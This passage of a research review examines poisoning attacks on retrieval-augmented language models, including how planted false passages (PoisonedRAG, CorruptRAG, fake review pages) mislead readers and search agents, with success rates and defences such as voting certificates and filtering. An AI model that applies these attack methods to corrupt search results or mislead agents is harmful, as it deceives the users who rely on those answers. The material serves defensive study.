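4. The retrieved context is the best-matching Wikipedia passage that lacks the answer.

They cut contexts to about 100 words so that length would not affect the comparison. The models saw two worked examples and had no instruction to abstain. A response counted as accurate if it contained the expected answer. Before any extra training, the accuracies were:

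| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SQuAD | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 43% | 49% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 45% | 49% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 46% | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59% | 44% | 49% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 51% | 56% | 66% |

HotpotQA came last of the four benchmarks for all 13 base models that Kim and colleagues tested. The researchers treat every passage as true, so when a passage conflicts with the original answer, they count the replacement as right and the original as wrong. The scores therefore do not measure resistance to false passages, and they do not show that TriviaQA is the safest benchmark or HotpotQA the most fragile.

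Two hypothetical readers show how resisting a false answer can lower the average score. Both know half the answers and read passages perfectly, and the four contexts count equally. The first always follows a passage that offers an answer, so it scores 100% on the original and conflicting contexts and 50% on each of the two irrelevant ones, for an average of 75%. The second differs only in rejecting a replacement answer when it knows the real one, so it scores 50% on the conflicting contexts and averages 62.5%.

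The scores also depend heavily on what the models know. A perfect passage-follower that knows a share K of the answers would score

(1 + 1 + K + K) / 4 = 50% + K/2

so a benchmark with better-known answers gets a higher score even if the false passage works every time. HotpotQA's scores below 50% mean that models also failed to find some answers in the informative contexts. Shortening the text may have contributed. Kim and colleagues kept 100 words around the answer, and for a multi-hop question that can remove the paragraph with the other necessary fact.

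Part of Kim and colleagues' error analysis bears on resistance. It looks separately at questions that a model reliably answered correctly without a context, meaning that at least 7 of its 10 responses were exactly right. When the context conflicted with the correct answer, Llama 3 8B kept its own answer on 39% of such questions from TriviaQA and NQ, and on 33% of those from the other five datasets. It gave the replacement answer on 45% and 53%, respectively. Kim and colleagues count the kept answers as errors, but a poisoning study would count most of them as successes. The model could also abstain in this test. The difference between the two groups of datasets is modest, and the published averages do not separate HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ.

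### What the reader already knows

Prior knowledge should matter most when the prompt contains nothing true, because a reader can then answer correctly only if it already knew the answer. It may explain some of the gap between NQ and HotpotQA, since models without passages did slightly better on NQ in the tests described earlier. But in the reader test by Su and colleagues, a single false passage lowered accuracy by about the same amount on both benchmarks.

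The model's prior knowledge may also have affected the RAG Security Bench results indirectly. If GPT-4o-mini could reliably answer a question without passages, it would be harder to write a passage that changed its answer, and PoisonedRAG would use up its attempts more often. That would fit the lower success rate on NQ, but Zhang, Xin and colleagues did not report which questions the model could answer without passages.

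### How much true evidence the search finds

BioASQ looks like the benchmark with the weakest search results. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured recall at 5, the share of a question's relevant documents that appear among the first five results:

| Retriever | NQ | HotpotQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE (dense) | 65% | 72% | 36% |
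| Contriever (dense) | 59% | 61% | 35% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 36% | 61% | 45% |

A BioASQ question can have many relevant abstracts. If there are ten, even a perfect retriever can fit only half of them into five places, so low recall does not mean that BioASQ readers receive a useful passage only a third of the time. HotpotQA has two relevant paragraphs per question, so even with a recall of 72%, the search may have found only one of the two for many questions.

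*RobustQA* (Han, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure better suited to this question, the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages. With ColBERTv2, a neural retriever trained on Bing queries, the share was 61% on BioASQ's factoid and list questions and 67% on NQ. With a dense retriever trained on NQ, it was 32% on BioASQ and 72% on NQ. How difficult BioASQ appears therefore depends heavily on the retriever. BioASQ questions also have more accepted answers, 2.6 on average against 1.8 for NQ, which makes an accidental match more likely.

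The answers support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B answered 61% of Perçin and colleagues' BioASQ questions correctly with BGE, compared with 71% when it received only relevant documents. Accuracy was therefore just 10 points lower with BGE, even though recall was 36%. However, some of the questions were yes/no questions that the model could have guessed.

Search quality matters within a benchmark, as the TriviaQA results with Contriever and E5 showed, but it is less useful for predicting differences between benchmarks. Contriever's recall was nearly the same on HotpotQA and NQ, yet PoisonedRAG's success rate with that retriever was 19 percentage points higher on HotpotQA.

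### Answer type, passage length and shared wording

RAG Security Bench allows a fairly clean comparison of answer types because it builds the BoolQ and SQuAD collections in the same way. Black-box PoisonedRAG supplied about 95% of the retrieved passages in both, but the attack succeeded on 65% of BoolQ's yes/no questions and 91% of SQuAD's questions. The yes/no format may have lowered the success rate, although it gave no clear protection in Bondarenko and Viehweger's BioASQ tests. The two sets of questions also cover different facts, and GPT-4o-mini may have known more of BoolQ's answers.

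Han and colleagues found that BioASQ's factoid and list questions closely resemble NQ questions in form. Their answers average 2.4 words, compared with 2.3 for NQ. Results on these questions should be easier to compare with results on the other benchmarks than results on yes/no questions would be.

There is an argument that passage length affects scores, but little evidence. *MIRAGE* criticises tests on NQ and HotpotQA as too simple to represent the long, dense documents in real systems. The objection is fair, but the paper's own results showed no consistent effect of length. Kim and colleagues kept length roughly constant and still found large differences in accuracy between benchmarks, so length can't be the only reason that scores differ. Nobody has kept the questions and false claims the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text.

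SQuAD was the easiest of the three benchmarks to attack, even though its questions share the most wording with their source passages. That overlap should help the true passage compete with planted ones, but a planted passage that contains the whole question outranks even a close match.

Wording could matter more when the attacker has to guess the question. When Perçin and colleagues used GPT-4o to pad questions with related but unnecessary detail, BM25's recall on BioASQ fell from 45% to 25%, while BGE's fell from 36% to 33%. Padding could also stop the retriever from finding a planted passage, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether it would help the attacker or the defender.

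### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have attacked all four benchmarks with the same retriever and reader. RAG Security Bench leaves out TriviaQA and BioASQ, and *MIRAGE* uses BioASQ but none of the other three. Recent work often uses familiar datasets. For example, *TRIS* (2026) tests its proposed defence on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. According to *HalluLens* (2025), *FaithEval* (2024) draws on eleven datasets, including all four benchmarks. But *FaithEval* measures faithfulness to the context, so its scores have the same problem as those from Kim and colleagues.

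The easiest first step would be to rescore the conflicting contexts that Kim and colleagues already have, marking the original answer as correct, and to report each benchmark separately. Ju and colleagues provide similar material for SQuAD and TriviaQA. For each question, their dataset includes the original and altered passages, both answers and the entity type. Researchers could use either dataset to rank the benchmarks by how well a reader model resists a false passage, but neither dataset tests retrieval.

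A full experiment would need to do the following:

1. Draw about 400 questions from each benchmark. That is enough to detect a 10-point difference between two rates near 50% about four times out of five, whereas 100 questions often miss it.
2. Record whether the reader can answer each question without passages, and count how many of the retrieved passages support the correct answer before any attack.
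3. Use the same capable model to write all the false passages, and keep only those that mislead a separate test model when it sees nothing else. Otherwise the comparison may measure the writer again.
4. Plant one, three and five passages per question, with the same retriever, reader and passage length throughout, and run a clean version and one with harmless extra passages as controls.
5. Count correct answers, endorsements of the attacker's answer and abstentions separately, with people checking a sample from each benchmark.

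For HotpotQA, one version of the experiment should always give the reader model both supporting paragraphs, to separate the difficulty of combining facts from that of finding them. The final comparison should match questions that the model answers equally well without retrieved passages and that have similar numbers of supporting passages. If TriviaQA's advantage disappeared after matching, it would be due to the benchmark's well-known and often-repeated answers, and an obscure trivia question would be no more resistant to corrupted passages than a SQuAD question.

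## Do newer and stronger models resist false passages better?

Newer models often resist false passages better than older ones, but one false document can still mislead very capable models. Models have become larger and know more, but size has mixed effects on resistance. Many now reason at length before they answer, which helped in the most direct tests. Many can also search again instead of relying on one set of results, but this helps only if the extra searches find independent evidence.

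### More knowledge, but closer obedience

When every passage is false, a model can usually answer correctly only from its parametric knowledge. Its accuracy is then roughly

A = K × r

where K is the share of questions it can answer without passages and r is the share of those answers that it keeps after reading the passages. Larger models usually have a higher K. Better instruction following can lower r, because RAG prompts often tell the model to answer from the passages. A model with K = 50% and r = 40% scores 20%, and so does one with K = 80% and r = 25%.

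An experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much a model's answers can depend on the prompt's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B received 37 questions, mostly about well-known facts. With no passages and a prompt asking for its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. With three passages per question, the prompt required it to answer only from them or reply that it lacked information. When all three were true but irrelevant, it abstained every time because the prompt ruled out using its own knowledge.

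Fasolino then altered passages after retrieval, by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation:

| Passages altered out of three | Right answers lost | Responses repeating the false detail | Responses abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column covers only questions the model answered correctly from unaltered passages, and the other two cover all responses. In many cases where the model no longer answered correctly, it abstained rather than giving a false answer. The rows also cover different mixes of questions, because the software could alter only passages that contained something it was programmed to change. A model with far more knowledge would have the same problem if it followed the prompt as strictly.

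### Larger models

Larger models can lose more right answers than smaller ones even when the passages are uncorrupted. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, researchers at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan tested 11 models on 1,500 questions from NQ, HotpotQA and ASQA, a benchmark whose answers draw on several sources. They gave the models 5 to 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages. All 11 scored above 80% on three measures of robustness: doing at least as well with retrieval as without, not getting worse as passages were added, and giving consistent results when the passages were reordered. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

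However, Llama 3 8B was more robust overall than the 70B version, mainly because of the first measure, the share of questions on which a model does at least as well with retrieval as without it. This is partly because a model that knows fewer answers has fewer to lose. If two models each lose a fifth of the answers they know, one that knows 40% of the answers scores 92% on this measure, and one that knows 80% scores 84%. The losses still matter to users. Mistral Large answered about 14% of the questions correctly without retrieval but wrongly with it, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval.

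Results with false passages are mixed too. In Park and Lee's TriviaQA test, the smaller Qwen1.5 model lost more than three times as large a share of its right answers to a false passage as the larger one did. But size made little difference in the HotpotQA reader test by Su and colleagues. There, a false passage reduced accuracy to 45% of the no-passage figure for Llama 3 8B and 47% for the 70B version, which was more accurate without a passage.

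The form of the misleading text may explain some of the disagreement. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that larger models were less affected by meaningful but misleading context, but more likely to copy words from meaningless context. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) used deceptive evidence that was hard to disprove, and found that larger models could end up believing the false claim more strongly. It measured belief on a five-point scale, so its results do not show how many answers would change.

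In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models false rules through worked examples instead of passages. The wording hinted that each rule was, for instance, someone's personal theory. They then measured how often the model answered a new question with the true answer rather than the one the false rule implied. From the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest tested (14 billion), this share fell from 27.6% to 24.1%, while the ability to learn from valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The fall is small, and worked examples encourage imitation more strongly than a passage does. Still, the larger models were much better at learning from the examples but no better at judging when to ignore them.

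### Newer models and different developers

In RAG Security Bench, Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared ten models from around early 2025 on NQ, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All were vulnerable, but Claude was markedly more resistant than the others, especially to attacks aiming at a particular wrong answer. Abstention may account for part of its advantage, because abstentions do not count towards the ASR. An earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, abstained on most HotpotQA questions when Su and colleagues gave it a false passage.

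In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models as shopping agents. The agents searched 72,039 real web pages mixed with 770 planted pages that promoted invented brands. One version of the planted pages only asserted the false claim, another worked it into a natural-looking guide or review, and a third backed it with fake ratings, certificates and reports. The table shows how often an agent that had seen an invented brand recommended it. For the last column, the prompt also warned about poisoned content.

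| Model | Plain claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with fake support | Fake support, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 48.1% |

Comparing the two Qwen models helps separate the effect of model size from that of model generation. The newer Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) recommended the invented brand much less often than the larger Qwen3.5 (397 billion). Qwen3.5 uses only about 17 billion parameters at a time, however, so the size difference is less extreme than it looks. Each percentage comes from about 60 runs, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

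GPT-5.6 Sol was also the best of six recent models in the false-rule test by Li and colleagues, choosing the true answer 55.1% of the time, compared with 44.8% for Kimi K3 and 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The developers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 have since released stronger models, which these experiments do not cover. Neither test used TriviaQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD or BioASQ. The closest evidence on question answering is the medical exam test by Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 gave up known answers at about half the rate of the much older Mistral-7B.

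### Reasoning before answering

The best test of reasoning switches it on and off in the same model. Bi and colleagues did this with two of their shopping agents, keeping the queries and web pages the same. These are the shares of runs in which the agent recommended an invented brand it had seen, over all three versions of the planted pages:

| Model | Prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
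| Kimi K3 | Ordinary | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Warning | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Ordinary | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Warning | 43.3% | 23.5% |

Reasoning reduced the rate by 9 to 20 points. It also made the agents better at recognising why the planted evidence was unreliable, as assessed by a judge model.

The benefit may depend on whether the model examines the passages while it reasons. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual method of putting passages in a reasoning model's prompt with passage injection, which puts them inside the model's own reasoning text. The model may be more likely to check them for errors there. In one example, a passage placed Northern Ireland in the United States. The model accepted this when the passage was in the prompt but corrected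 it when the passage was in the reasoning.

Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models either three random passages or a counterfactual passage made by entity substitution. Injection raised F1 in almost all cases, and the gains were especially clear on counterfactual passages. The model trained by imitation gained less. Injection made little difference to the larger models when they received only true passages that contained the answer.

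On HotpotQA questions that require following a chain of facts, with ordinary BM25 results, injecting the passages into the model's reasoning raised F1 from 35.4% to 40.4% for Qwen3 8B and from 43.3% to 45.0% for Qwen3 32B. Putting only the instructions for using the passages into the reasoning, with the passages left in the prompt, gave the 8B model the same gain. The study included only models that reason before answering, so it does not compare them with models that answer immediately.

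Reasoning can also help the attacker, because a model that reasons carefully from false premises will reach a false conclusion. *The Facade of Truth* found that stronger reasoning could increase belief in a false claim when the evidence was misleading but well structured.

### Agents that can search again

In principle, an agent that finds conflicting results could keep searching until it knows which to trust. Two studies tested whether agents do this by adding one false document to a collection that still had enough true evidence to answer the question.

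In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) invented four worlds, with 15,476 articles in total, so that agents could not rely on prior knowledge. They put a false article at the top of the agent's first search results. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 tasks that require combining business records, such as finding which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The false document was an ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong answer.

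| Study | Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Web | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Synthetic Web | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Synthetic Web | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| Synthetic Web | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| DRNOISE | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DRNOISE | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| DRNOISE | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| DRNOISE | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

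Models that were more accurate without false passages did not always resist them better. GPT-5 was much more accurate than o3 without the false article, but only slightly more accurate with it. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the tasks without the false summary, but MiMo almost always failed when it was added.

In both tests, as with poisoned passages on HotpotQA, the false document has a large advantage because it states an answer outright, while the agent has to piece the true one together from several documents. When *DRNOISE* replaced some of the records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false summary present rose to 63%, from 12% in the single run used for comparison. When the prompt contained all the relevant records, so that the model didn't have to search, accuracy reached 91% despite the false summary. GPT-5.4 could usually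 reject the false claim once it had the evidence, but it often stopped searching too soon.

The number of searches supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false summary and 4.5 with it. GPT-5 made about 6.5 search and reading requests per question in the invented worlds whether or not the false article was present, although it could have made many more. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, but the sample was small and covered only one world.

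*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of stopping too soon. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to disprove a false claim, and before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the claim. If every search makes progress and the agent always rejects a disproved claim, the chance of a false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

When s is 20%, this is 20% if one search is enough and 59% if the agent needs four. Raising the limit on searches would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised accuracy only from 12% to 28%. More specific prompts raised it to 64–67%, but they told the agent to distinguish summaries from underlying records, which gave away the form of the attack.

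### When another search helps

Searching again can help if independent sources state the right answer. It should help more on TriviaQA than on SQuAD because TriviaQA's answers appear in more sources, but none of these studies tested search agents on either benchmark.

The shopping-agent study again provides the comparison closest to a direct test. Bi and colleagues either gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B the full text of the top results from one search or let them search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. Both models recommended the invented brands less often when they could search repeatedly, with or without a warning, but they did not become reliably better at explaining what was wrong with the planted pages.

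Searching more helps much less when the attacker controls most of the available pages. An invented brand has no genuine reviews, so a search for its name can return several planted pages that seem to confirm one another. Across all ten models, warned agents found and read independent evidence in about 17% of runs, however elaborate the planted pages were. They recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of runs when the pages made a plain claim and 38.6% when the pages included fake support. Checking changed their recommendation less often when the planted pages looked well supported.

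Rewording a search can sometimes avoid planted passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks were less effective in conversations where the system rewrote each question using earlier turns, because the planted text matched the original wording. This may not help much on HotpotQA, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a reworded question still retrieved every planted passage. In RAG Security Bench, attacks were much less successful against FLARE, which skips retrieval when it seems unnecessary. Skipping retrieval can help only when the model already knows the answer.

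Real searches can also return bad evidence even when no attacker has planted it. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that access to Google Search made an agent more likely to accept risky medical treatments, often because it had found unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

Even true pages can mislead an agent if they answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added such pages to agents' search results. For example, an agent asked for the official winner of a Best Picture award might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. On 100 questions from XBench, a benchmark for search agents, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, from 65.0% to 52.7% for GPT-5 mini, and from 74.3% to 71.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The added pages appeared in the search results for every question the researchers examined, but Tongyi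 opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in only 2.

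## Can voting or filtering recover the right answer?

Many defences change the evidence the reader model receives or the way the system combines its answers, while leaving the model itself unchanged. They can recover the right answer only if a true passage or the model's parametric knowledge supplies it. Without either source, a defence can suppress the attacker's answer, but the user will get no answer or a different wrong one.

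### Searching again and counting repeats

If an attacker alters Barack Obama's birthplace in the article about him, the article about his mother may still have the right one. Weller and colleagues built a defence on this idea:

1. The reader answers the question from 100 retrieved passages.
2. The system counts how many of those passages contain that answer, and keeps the answer if there are more than five.
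3. Otherwise, GPT-3 writes about ten new questions that should have the same answer but use very different words.
4. The system retrieves 100 passages for each new question, and the reader answers from each set.
5. The system discards answers found in five or fewer passages of their set and takes the most common of the rest.

GPT-3's new questions don't always have the same answer as the original. When the original question was what year Picasso died, one of the new questions was how old he was. This does little harm because the reader still answers the original question and uses the new one only to find passages.

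With 100 poisoned articles, the defence raised FiD's exact match on TriviaQA from 13.8% to 33.2%. The largest gain on NQ was 14 points. Adding even one new question helped. Replacing GPT-3 with Vicuna, an open model, changed the NQ results by less than four points.

In the 33.2% test, all the passages retrieved for the original question were poisoned, but the rest of Wikipedia was clean and the new searches could reach it. An attacker who guessed where those searches would lead could poison those pages too. Exact match starts at 100% in this test, so about two thirds of the right answers were still lost with the defence in place.

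The counting rule measures only how often an answer appears, so if six passages contain the same false answer, the system accepts it at step 2 and never searches again. Weller and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for rarely mentioned people and things. It would probably help little with a SQuAD question whose answer appears in only one paragraph, but they tested it only on TriviaQA and NQ.

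### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence published in 2024, has the reader model answer from each passage separately, so a false passage can affect only one of those answers. It then ranks the keywords in the answers and uses the ranking to produce a final answer. A simplified version would count each answer as one vote.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Six lead the reader to the right answer, and the other four lead it to abstain. An attacker then replaces m of the passages. In the worst case, all m had supported the right answer and all m now support the same false one:

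| Passages replaced (m) | Votes for the right answer, at least | Votes for the false answer, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Possible tie |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Possibly false |

The right answer is safe for m up to 2. More generally, if it has v votes and the most popular wrong answer has w, it is safe as long as

v − m > w + m, or m < (v − w) / 2

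This kind of guarantee is called a certificate. It covers any text the attacker might write, as long as the number of replaced passages stays within the limit. It requires the reader to process each passage separately, because in a shared prompt one false passage could change how the reader interprets the other nine. The certificate guarantees only that the winning answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong because six clean passages repeat a common error.

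The margin depends on how many retrieved passages support the right answer. On NQ, usually only one of the top five does. With v = 1 and w = 0, m must be less than one half, so even one replaced passage can make the vote fail. TriviaQA should allow a larger margin because more of its retrieved passages state the answer.

### A certificate without separate answers

Running the reader once per passage is slow. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the passages' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. By default, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It looks for the most central combination, the one that needs the smallest radius to include more than half of all the combinations. It then averages the embeddings of those three passages, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the average to the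 reader in place of the text. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, Llama 3 8B turns the average back into text.

This design assumes that most combinations contain no false passage. If K is the number of retrieved passages, m the number of false ones and n the size of each combination, the requirement is

C(K − m, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With one false passage among eight, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the default settings cover a single false passage. Tan and colleagues describe their main test as 20% poisoning, but they round down, which gives one passage in eight, or 12.5%. Retrieving 12 passages would cover two false ones, and retrieving 16 would cover three.

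PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far an attack can move the chosen centre. Both before and after the attack, more than half of the combinations lie within some distance R of the centre. Any two majorities of the same set share at least one member, so the two centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre is slow, so the published bound uses an approximation and is three times an estimated radius.

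This guarantee is much weaker than the one from voting, because it doesn't cover whether the answer changes. The bounds are also loose. For Mistral 7B on NQ under PoisonedRAG, the average bound is 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and for Vicuna 7B it is about 100 degrees. Embeddings at 90 degrees to each other have a cosine similarity of zero, so the Vicuna bound would allow the average embedding to become unrelated to the original.

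PRA-RAG performs better in experiments than its certificate guarantees. In one test with 20 passages, four of them false, only 28% of the five-passage combinations were clean. This was too few to meet the certificate's requirement, yet the ASR was at most 2%. Averaging seems to explain part of this. On HotpotQA, the ASR was 13% when Vicuna received the three chosen passages as ordinary text and 0% when it received their average.

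PRA-RAG took 6.0 seconds per NQ question, compared with 27.0 for RobustRAG. With 16 passages, checking every combination took 68 seconds, but checking a random sample of 200 combinations took 11.

### Does separating the passages harm HotpotQA?

Answering from one passage at a time should work poorly for multi-hop questions. In the question about Sachin Warrier's former employer, one passage names the company and another gives its headquarters location. Neither answers the question alone, so the reader would have to abstain on both or rely on memory. A planted passage that answers the whole question would then win with a single vote.

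Tan and colleagues compared several defences on HotpotQA and NQ, with one PoisonedRAG passage among eight. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, which both draw on the model's own knowledge, are included for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Reader | Defence | HotpotQA: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | NQ: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 55 | 17 | 48 | 61 | 26 | 46 |
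| | RobustRAG | 57 | 56 | 24 | 67 | 66 | 9 |
| | PRA-RAG | 49 | 37 | 3 | 60 | 62 | 1 |
| | AstuteRAG | 35 | 35 | 9 | 48 | 47 | 5 |
| | TrustRAG | 50 | 45 | 10 | 65 | 62 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 55 | 23 | 43 | 67 | 31 | 45 |
| | RobustRAG | 44 | 31 | 10 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| | PRA-RAG | 50 | 49 | 0 | 53 | 49 | 1 |
| | AstuteRAG | 34 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 44 | 19 |
| | TrustRAG | 36 | 30 | 7 | 51 | 49 | 6 |

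The results do not clearly show that separating the passages hurts accuracy on multi-hop questions. RobustRAG, which separates them, raised Mistral's clean accuracy on HotpotQA by two points and lowered Vicuna's by 11. But Vicuna lost even more on NQ, 19 points, so the loss can't be attributed to multi-hop questions. AstuteRAG, which does not separate the passages, had the largest losses on clean HotpotQA. Some of these figures are uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives PRA-RAG's clean HotpotQA accuracy with Mistral as 38% instead of 49%.

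These results don't prove that separation is harmless either. Many HotpotQA questions have shortcuts, and the search often misses one of the two necessary paragraphs, so even an ordinary reader can't combine them. A better test would give the reader both paragraphs and use only questions that need both.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* includes a similar test, although its defence separates passages less strictly than RobustRAG does. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on all earlier tokens, so the model's representation of a passage depends on the passages before it. The defence, document-sparse attention, stops passages from drawing on each other, but the question and answer can still draw on all the passages.

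The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions that required at least two paragraphs, and the prompt contained only the paragraphs needed. Sparse attention lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral, so the models could still combine facts, but less accurately. Brief training with sparse attention on other HotpotQA questions removed the loss and raised Llama's accuracy to 92%. The ordinary models did not get the same training, so some of that gain may come from practice on HotpotQA.

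### Removing suspicious passages

Filters differ in the criteria they use to flag suspicious text. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each document into single facts and uses a language model to score how credible each one is. Other filters compare the passages with one another or with the reader model's stored knowledge. Sparse attention also aims to reduce the influence of false passages, though it is not a filter.

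| Defence | How it works | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages, removes suspicious groups, then has the reader use its own knowledge with what is left | True passages can also resemble one another, and the reader may not know the answer |
| AstuteRAG | Has the reader write down what it knows, merges this with the passages and answers from the result | The reader may not know the answer |
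| RAGDefender | Uses similarities between passages to find and remove false ones | A single false passage has no similar partner |
| ReliableRAG | Scores single facts for credibility and relevance, then links the best ones into a chain | The scoring model may not recognise a plausible falsehood |
| Sparse attention | Stops passages from affecting how the model represents one another | Several false passages can still outweigh the true ones |

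Which defence works best can depend on the number of false passages. These are the sparse-attention study's results, in percent, with Llama 8B and five retrieved passages. Both scores use string matching.

| False passages | Defence | TriviaQA: right | ASR | HotpotQA: right | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 54 | 47 | 15 | 68 |
| 1 | RAGDefender | 49 | 43 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | Sparse attention | 69 | 20 | 23 | 41 |
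| 1 | Both | 59 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | None | 43 | 62 | 11 | 77 |
| 2 | RAGDefender | 64 | 25 | 21 | 32 |
| 2 | Sparse attention | 45 | 46 | 13 | 63 |
| 2 | Both | 60 | 23 | 18 | 28 |

With RAGDefender, the system was more accurate with two false passages than with one, so an attacker would do more damage by planting only one. When only one passage is false, RAGDefender may be removing true passages that resemble each other. The problem largely disappeared with ten retrieved passages, where RAGDefender raised TriviaQA accuracy from 57% to 68% against a single false passage. Using both defences avoids the worst results of either, but an operator who knew how many passages were false would get higher accuracy by choosing the defence that works better for that number.

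Sparse attention is often better at suppressing the false answer than at recovering the true one. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, it lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 23% but raised accuracy only from 69% to 70%.

The study suggests that ordinary attention lets false passages distort the model's representation of true ones. This can't explain the single-passage results in the table, because the false passage came last and tokens can't attend to later ones. Sparse attention must have helped in some other way, perhaps by stopping the false passage from attending to the true ones. In a separate NQ test with three readers, the ASR fell by an average of 16 points whether the false passage came first or last.

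ReliableRAG targets multi-hop questions. It ranks each fact by

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

and has a language model choose facts one at a time until they are enough to answer the question. Jiang, Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with ten ordinary documents. With Llama 3 8B and no defence, adding one false document lowered exact match from 49.9% to 19.3%. ReliableRAG raised it to 55.1% in what the paper calls the ideal setting, presumably one where the credibility scores already reflect which documents are false. When a language model had to produce the scores, the best result was 40.3%. Simply deleting documents with low scores gave 38.6%, so judging credibility is the main difficulty, and the more elaborate method adds little with this reader. The gain over deletion was about five points with Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

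A detector can also look for unusual changes in the model's output. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, had Llama 3.1 8B summarise sets of passages for 100 HotpotQA questions. The detector flagged a summary if its embedding, or the model's uncertainty or internal activations, differed too much from those for up to ten sets known to be clean. It missed 19.5% of the sets containing poisoned passages (486 of 2,496). Levi did not measure how often it flagged clean sets, so we can't tell from this study whether the detector would be usable.

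### When nearly every passage is false

RAG Security Bench reports harsher tests, in which Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried seven defences on NQ, again with GPT-4o-mini reading five passages. Under the two attacks in the table, about 95% of the passages the model received were planted. One defence, InstructRAG, has the model explain how the passages support its answer and tells it to use its own knowledge if they are unhelpful or harmful.

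| Defence | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | ASR | CorruptRAG, rewritten: accuracy | ASR | Accuracy when the attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 4% | 88% | 99% |
| InstructRAG | 39% | 57% | 37% | 62% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% | 58% | 23% | 69% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 46% | 26% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 70% | 4% | 82% |

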